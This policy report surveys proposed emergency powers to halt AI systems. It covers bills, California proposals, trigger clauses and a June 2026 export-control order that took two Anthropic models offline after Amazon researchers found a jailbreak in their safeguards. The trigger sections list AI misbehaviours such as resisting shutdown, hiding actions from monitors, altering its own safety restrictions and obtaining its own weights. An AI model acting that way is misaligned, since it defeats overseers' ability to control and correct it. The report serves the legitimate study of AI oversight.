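# Emergency powers to halt AI development: triggers, decision-makers and review

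## What an emergency power to halt AI is, and who has proposed one

An emergency power to halt AI lets a named public body order a company to immediately stop training, running or releasing an AI system when conditions already set in law are met. Such an order is an *emergency halt order*. The company must comply first, and a full review of the case follows. An order may instead restrict the system, for instance by slowing it down.

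Regulators have long held similar powers over aircraft, banks and medicines, but nearly all such powers over AI are still only proposals. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department had to use export-control law to take two models offline from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. That law was awkward to use for this purpose, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which announced one of the bills described below.

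### Licences, moratoria and voluntary pauses

A company that needs a licence may not act until an authority approves, whereas a company subject to an emergency power may carry on until an authority tells it to stop. One Californian ballot initiative, number 25-0034, contains both kinds of power. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office's official analysis of the measure, describes a seven-member commission that would issue, modify or revoke a yearly certification for each large AI company after reviewing the company's plan for preventing harm. The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. Because certification depends on the quality of the plan and an emergency order depends on imminent danger, a company with a valid certification could presumably still receive an order.

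A general moratorium stops a whole class of AI work by every developer, even if no one has found fault with a particular system. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from AI risks. An emergency halt order, by contrast, requires a finding about a particular system or developer, and it should lapse when the danger ends.

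A company can also stop voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Common Dreams reported the announcement in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic chose when the delay began and how long it would last, and could have changed either decision.

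Actual proposals mix these devices. The outline for legislation released with Amodei's announcement includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor. This is a speed limit because it would apply to every such model, safe or not. The outline would also let the government block models it deems unsafe after independent testing. This works much like a licence if the test has to come before release, but it is an emergency power if officials can block a model already in use.

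### The terms

These powers usually apply to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters tend to use money or computing power as a proxy. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover a system trained with over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, provided that an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would instead cover any developer of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A big developer's newest model, with no sales yet,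 would therefore fall within Anthropic's definition but may well fall outside the House bill's.

A *trigger* is an event or finding that permits or requires an order. With an *automatic trigger*, the consequence follows without anyone deciding that it should. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends that governments prepare contingency powers for AI crises, which should come into play automatically under pre-defined conditions. In that design, the government automatically gains the authority to act, but an official must still choose to use it. A scheme in which the halt itself is automatic goes much further.

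An emergency power to halt AI can fail in two ways. A *wrongful halt* stops a system that was not dangerous, which harms the developer and everyone who relied on the system. A *missed danger* is a dangerous system that nobody stopped. If the law demands less evidence before an order, there will be fewer missed dangers but more wrongful halts, and demanding more evidence has the opposite effect. A drafter who wants fewer of both therefore needs better or quicker evidence.

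Some of that evidence would come from *certifiers*, outside bodies that test a system or a developer and vouch for the result. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on such bodies. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A *certifier miss* is a danger that was present when the certifier tested for it, but that the certifier did not report and somebody else later found.

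*Review before* is an independent check that an order must pass before it takes effect, and *review after* is one that comes while the order is already in force. Anthropic's draft bill requires review before, because only a federal judge could issue the suspension. A report that Newsom's administration published in November 2026 proposes review after, with a shutdown order binding the developer immediately, pending judicial review, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu Agency's account.

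### Why decide in advance

*Pre-commitment* means deciding in advance what will happen in a given situation, so that nobody has to choose under pressure. Chatham House argues for it because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. Its example is the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases. A US-led amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was fully drafted years before it was politically possible to adopt it. When adoption became possible in 2016, governments could agree on it relatively quickly.

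The analogy is loose. Diplomats adopting a treaty amendment do not have to act within hours, and the example is better evidence that a text should be ready in advance than that an early text will fit the event. Chatham House allows for this by asking for modular texts that can be amended later. Writing the standard early would also keep officials from having to decide how much danger is too much while they are still finding out how dangerous the system is, when the developer can contest both points at once. The developer also has an advantage in such a dispute because private companies control most of the information about what their systems can do and how they fail.

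A company also has a motive to break a promise to stop, because keeping it may be far more expensive than the almost costless act of making it. By the time the company has to stop, a valuable model is nearly finished and rivals are still at work.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed to halt development of their most advanced models if the risks passed certain thresholds. In the extreme case, they pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back down. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, noted that the pledge had no legal force and defined no specific thresholds, and that competitors who had not signed were free to ignore it. The participants said they would define the thresholds before the next summit.

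Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

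This is only one company's revision, and the six-week delay in November suggests that Anthropic will still slow down when it sees reason to. But the new condition is troubling because the promise lapses when a developer has no clear lead. Developers in such a close race have the most to lose by pausing and are most tempted to skimp on safeguards, so outsiders can't rely much on the promise.

Governments drop commitments too. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The accord on AI regulation that he signed with six technology executives in September 2026 is voluntary. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order or a voluntary accord. But if it only permits an official to order a halt, the official can still do nothing, and will face some of the same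 pressure that the company did. Full pre-commitment requires a duty to act or an automatic trigger. The American and British proposals below, as their sponsors and the press have described them, mostly permit a halt rather than require one.

### Who has proposed one

| Instrument | Sponsor | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Law, applying in stages |
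| California ballot initiative 25-0034 | Citizens' initiative | Official analysis of 20 January 2026 | No such power in force in California as of November |
| Amendment to the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Alex Sobel MP (Labour and Co-operative) | About May 2026 | Proposed with the support of 11 MPs and without government endorsement |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
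| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Late July 2026, going by its number | Introduced; Trahan is reworking it |
| Senate draft on catastrophic risk | Senators John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | Press reports of September 2026 | No agreed text; talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Company confirmed it on 16 October 2026 | Private draft, in circulation among lawmakers |
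| "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" | California Government Operations Agency | 16 November 2026 | Recommendations; needs legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | Outline of 19 November 2026 | Bill text still to come |

Only the EU's AI Act is law, and on its original timetable the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. The British amendment would give a minister emergency powers over data centres and AI systems. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* lists supporters from both Labour and the Conservatives.

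Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. Crowell & Moring date the FRONTIER Act to June, but its number is higher than that of Lieu's bill of 23 July, which suggests it was introduced later. Broadband Breakfast traces it to a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan published a summary of a new version on 19 November and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

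The Senate draft became public in mid-September, when Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws. Senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Cruz conceded that the two parties did not agree on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

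The newest federal proposal is still an outline. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", and Beyer says in it that the sponsors are still seeking input on the wording. Senator Mark Warner's policy framework of July 2026 contains a different SAFE AI Act, which concerns the testing of models. Neither Anthropic nor the press has named a sponsor in Congress for Anthropic's bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which wrote the bill, is one of the companies it would regulate.

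California may act first. Newsom commissioned the report by executive order in September, and four outside experts advised the agency that wrote it. State legislators could introduce bills starting 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

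Federal prospects are harder to predict. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus about which core ideas could reach a final bill, and that the president has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate, four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills there, and at least 259 to 173 in the House. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

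### The central problem

Anyone who drafts such a power has to decide how much checking must come before the order. A system that is breaking into other companies' networks can do its damage in hours, while a judge, a rival laboratory or a panel of experts may need days to form a view, by which time the order may be too late to prevent the harm. But if the body issuing the order does not have to consult anyone, the decision depends on its judgment alone, based on incomplete evidence, much of it supplied by the company it is about to shut down. That body could be wrong about the danger, or it could be right but acting for another reason, such as a quarrel with the developer. In the first hours, an outsider would have little means of telling whether either was the case.

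## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched the models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Officials said Anthropic had refused to fix a dangerous flaw. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things.

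### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and patching software vulnerabilities before attackers can use them. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

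Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the government's involvement to a White House call on Thursday 11 June about an unrelated subject. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak, and officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all laboratories' frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

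Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's source said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about a flaw that Anthropic thought trivial, and officials set a deadline only at 1 pm. The deadline passed at 2:30 pm, Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

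Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

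Americans therefore lost access only as a side effect. If Anthropic had been able to tell its American users from the others, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak that alarmed the government.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build them.

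The government eased the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 was the less guarded of the two models, but Anthropic was giving it only to a short list of organisations that the government could vet.

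Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more innocent requests during routine coding. Anthropic also committed to give government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while its best products were offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

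### The legal instrument

Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of his department, administers them. His letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but none was nearly as broad as this one.

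The letter is useful in an emergency because officials can prepare one in an afternoon, but the department still needs legal authority for the control. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, so even a Canadian civilian needed a licence. He did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

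The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems closer to this case. But four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the next paragraph of the statute as requiring (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

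The letter applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a *deemed export*. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An engineering firm that shows controlled designs to a foreign employee in Ohio may therefore need an export licence, even though the designs stay in the country.

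### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

The deemed-export rule applies only to a *release* of technology, and it is doubtful that using Fable 5 involved one. Users type questions and get answers without seeing the model's source code or its weights, the billions of numbers that would let someone else run a copy. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

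According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department's most promising reply relies on *distillation*, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If answers let a rival rebuild much of the model, giving access starts to look like handing over the technology. But an engineer can also laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make model access a release when it does not make sharing object code one.

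Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes a more favorable view of the government's case. Of the three things he says the department might control, the weights fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. It could also lock out some of the researchers who had to fix the flaw. Particular answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition.

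The third possibility is all access to the running model, which Lutnick restricted. According to Rozenshtein, a ban that broad needs a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters are too weak to block dangerous answers, so all access must stop. The legal argument then depends on how good the filters were, which the two sides disputed.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick named the models but did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items that such answers would help someone build. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This also counts against the department, because the bill would have had little purpose if the existing rules clearly covered remote use, although legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt.

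Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not consider how badly § 744.22 fits a worldwide ban. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Bullock's view looks stronger given the letter's text.

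Other laws would have been little help. Sanctions law covers a wider range of transactions than export law, but Congress has excluded "informational materials" from it, and a model's answers may well qualify. The department could have tried to add the models to its standing list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

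### The Legion suit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform around Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations. Legion also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials.

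Seven days later, the government lifted the controls. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore left open whether answering a prompt can be an export, and the department could make the same argument again. In this case, review after the order depended on a customer willing to pay for a lawsuit.

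### How serious the flaw was

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly".

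On the night of the order, Anthropic described the technique very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

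By then Anthropic had run the comparison in more detail. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight other models Anthropic tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, blocking foreigners' access to Fable 5 did not keep these particular abilities from them.

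Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large financial stake in the results. But the government could easily check them by giving the same models the same prompts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also sided with the company. After reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

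In reply to the comparison, one official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, Amazon's researchers exposed a serious problem by getting past Fable 5's safeguards at all, because the safeguards restrict access to the abilities of Mythos. Even if a weak model could do what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, their success may still raise doubts about whether the safeguards would block more dangerous uses.

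How worrying this is depends on how far the jailbreak went. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would expose only harmless behaviour. It argues that Amazon's technique got only into this safety margin. A *universal jailbreak*, which opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour at once, would be worse. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably be found. Amazon's discovery was therefore consistent with the earlier testing, whether or not it counts as a certifier miss.

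The testing can't rule out an undiscovered universal jailbreak, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. But every other model carries the same risk, so that risk cannot justify stopping only this one. Anthropic says the government's own testers, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the order against Fable 5 was probably a wrongful halt, though classified evidence could change that judgement.

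The order may have had another reason. The jailbreak is a poor explanation for the ban on Mythos 5, because Anthropic was already providing that model with fewer safeguards, and only to trusted partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied this. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

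Lutnick's letter of 26 June also fits this explanation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote of "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means goods ending up with someone who should not have them. If diversion was the real worry, it was more relevant to exports than the jailbreak was. But Lutnick did not give it as a reason on 12 June, so Anthropic could not answer it.

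### The order as an emergency decision

The decision-makers were mostly political officials. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, lists Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides. It lists nobody from CAISI. Officials may have consulted CAISI's testers without Politico hearing of it, but a decision about the strength of a model's safeguards should have started with the testers.

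The government's main evidence was a report from Amazon, which had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. Amazon is a fairly credible source because it stood to lose from what it reported. However, Jassy had raised a concern about all frontier models, and the government acted against only one developer. Anthropic said officials gave it only verbal evidence, and that it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order.

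Lutnick's letter gave no reasons. Officials gave some to reporters, and Sacks gave more on social media, but neither replaces a finding that the company can contest. In an August letter, senators were still complaining of an "undisclosed national security concern" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

The order also had no end date, applying "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but the four House members still had to ask what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide. Sacks said the government would lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, which was achievable, whereas safeguards that nobody could ever bypass were not. Anthropic had to negotiate for two weeks without knowing which of these conditions it had to meet.

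The shutdown took a commercial product away from its users three days after launch, when Anthropic had just filed for a stock-market listing. Allied countries lost a tool for defending their networks. The effects spread to other developers. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, CNA reported. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, argues that the government had created a mandatory clearance system for new models ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that ruled one out.

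The government's action can be defended. It had no power designed for the purpose, and it heard from a credible source that a model with exceptional hacking abilities had a hole in its safeguards. It asked the developer to act, and when the developer declined, it got the model offline about a day after the first call. If the jailbreak had been universal, taking a week to study it could have been disastrous. The government also reversed itself within three weeks, which is quick for an export control. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models.

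The case against the order is that officials imposed it by secret letter, under a law Congress made for another purpose, on a company already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating that decision. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, and the reported worries about diversion suggest that some had a genuine security concern. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism.

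The need to act quickly is a much better excuse for the first evening than for the 18 days. A few hours on a Friday may not have been enough to test Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things, but a few days surely were. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models had the capability that worried him, and whether he had judged them all by the same standard. If he had published that comparison in the first week, it would have shown whether the government had good reason to single out Anthropic.

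## Writing the trigger

No statute or regulation defined the threshold that officials applied to Anthropic's models in June, so the company could not show that Fable 5 fell below it. A developer at least knows what it has to disprove when the trigger is written down.

A trigger clause must specify which systems it covers and when an order can be issued. An order can depend on harm that has already occurred, how a system behaves, what it can do in a test, or whether its developer has followed a required process. Most proposals combine several of these criteria because each misses dangers that another might cover.

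### Harm, behaviour, capability and process

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains a simple harm trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order if a covered system did something its developer or operator had not intended and caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Because the trigger doesn't specify how the harm must arise, it could cover accidents its drafters didn't foresee. It is also hard to abuse, because an official can't easily fabricate ten deaths. But the Secretary couldn't use it until people had died or lost money, and investigators may then need weeks to prove that the AI system was the cause. If an agent stole a little from each of a million bank accounts, the losses could pass $100 million before anyone connected the thefts.

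The same bill lists system behaviour that would permit an order even if nobody had come to harm: interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability or an action from monitors, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, or obtaining its own weights. The main attraction of a behaviour trigger is that such behaviour may occur well before any damage. The weakness is that concealment can permit an order only if someone detects it. Behaviour triggers can also miss misuse, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions to write malware has neither resisted a shutdown nor hidden anything.

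The bill's definition of loss of control is much broader than its examples suggest. It covers any scenario outside testing in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The examples come after the word "including", so they do not limit the definition. A coding agent that deleted some files nobody had asked it to touch would arguably qualify.

A capability trigger depends on what a system can do in a test, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. A regulator could use it to stop a dangerous system before it has done anything. But a capability may be fairly harmless behind good safeguards. Competing developers also often reach the same capability at about the same time, so a consistent regulator would have to stop several of them or none. The June order was close to a capability trigger with no published threshold. Neither House bill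 would let an official act on a test score alone, although a score could help support the finding of catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act requires.

A process trigger depends only on whether the developer did what the law required. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is a pure example. It would bar anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations without complying with a testing programme at the Energy Department, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that violators would face steep daily fines. An official can see from a file that a test is missing, without judging how dangerous the system is.

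A process trigger can stop a safe system because its paperwork is late and let a dangerous one keep running because its paperwork is in order. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban also applies only to deployment, so it would not cover a system that the developer was running internally. A missing report or a certifier's admission that it overlooked something is a good reason to demand answers within a day, but on its own it is a poor reason to shut down a service that millions of people use.

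### The clauses compared

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order. The clause may change in Trahan's new version.

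Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable, imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from one of three causes, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists as a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The government therefore could not use the clause against a model that was about to crash a stock market by mistake, unless the model had also evaded those controls.

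Accounts of California's November report describe its trigger differently. UA.News reports that officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says the state would step in only when there is grave danger and the company cannot or will not act. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which carries the governor's announcement, mentions only "an emergency".

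These accounts are compatible if the state would need both evidence of danger and evidence that the company had failed to deal with it before intervening. But a legislator turning the report into a bill has to decide whether to require the company's failure. If the bill requires it, the state must first give the company a chance to act, which takes time but avoids orders against companies that are already fixing the problem.

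The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a ballot initiative, is the most detailed text. It would let a state commission act on "substantial evidence" of a clear and present danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or active circumvention of required safety controls.

| Proposal | What it covers | What permits an order | Deadline for reports |
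|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with over $100 million of computing; operators earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | An incident outside testing: interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days after the company becomes aware |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; for a provisional order, a preliminary determination | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent (June draft) |
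| Anthropic's draft bill | The most powerful models | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a named cause | 72 hours for an outside evaluator that finds such a risk |
| California's report | Major developers of advanced models | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control; on some accounts, only if the developer fails to act | 48 hours, or 24 hours if catastrophe is imminent |
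| California initiative 25-0034 | Large developers with substantial research in California and a system above a capability threshold | Substantial evidence of catastrophic danger, imminent loss of control, or circumvention of safety controls | 14 or 45 days' notice before a major gain in capability |
| SAFE AI Act | Awaits bill text | "Dangerous" models; clause awaits bill text | Awaits bill text |

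The Senate draft is no more precise than the SAFE AI Act's outline. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that negotiators were still discussing how far the power to block unsafe models would go.

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The phrase "credible risk of a covered incident" appears elsewhere in the bill, in a passage about the shutdown tools that developers must maintain. Anadolu Agency reports that Lieu cited the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind. But his bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because researchers found Amazon's jailbreak by testing the model and it had hurt nobody.

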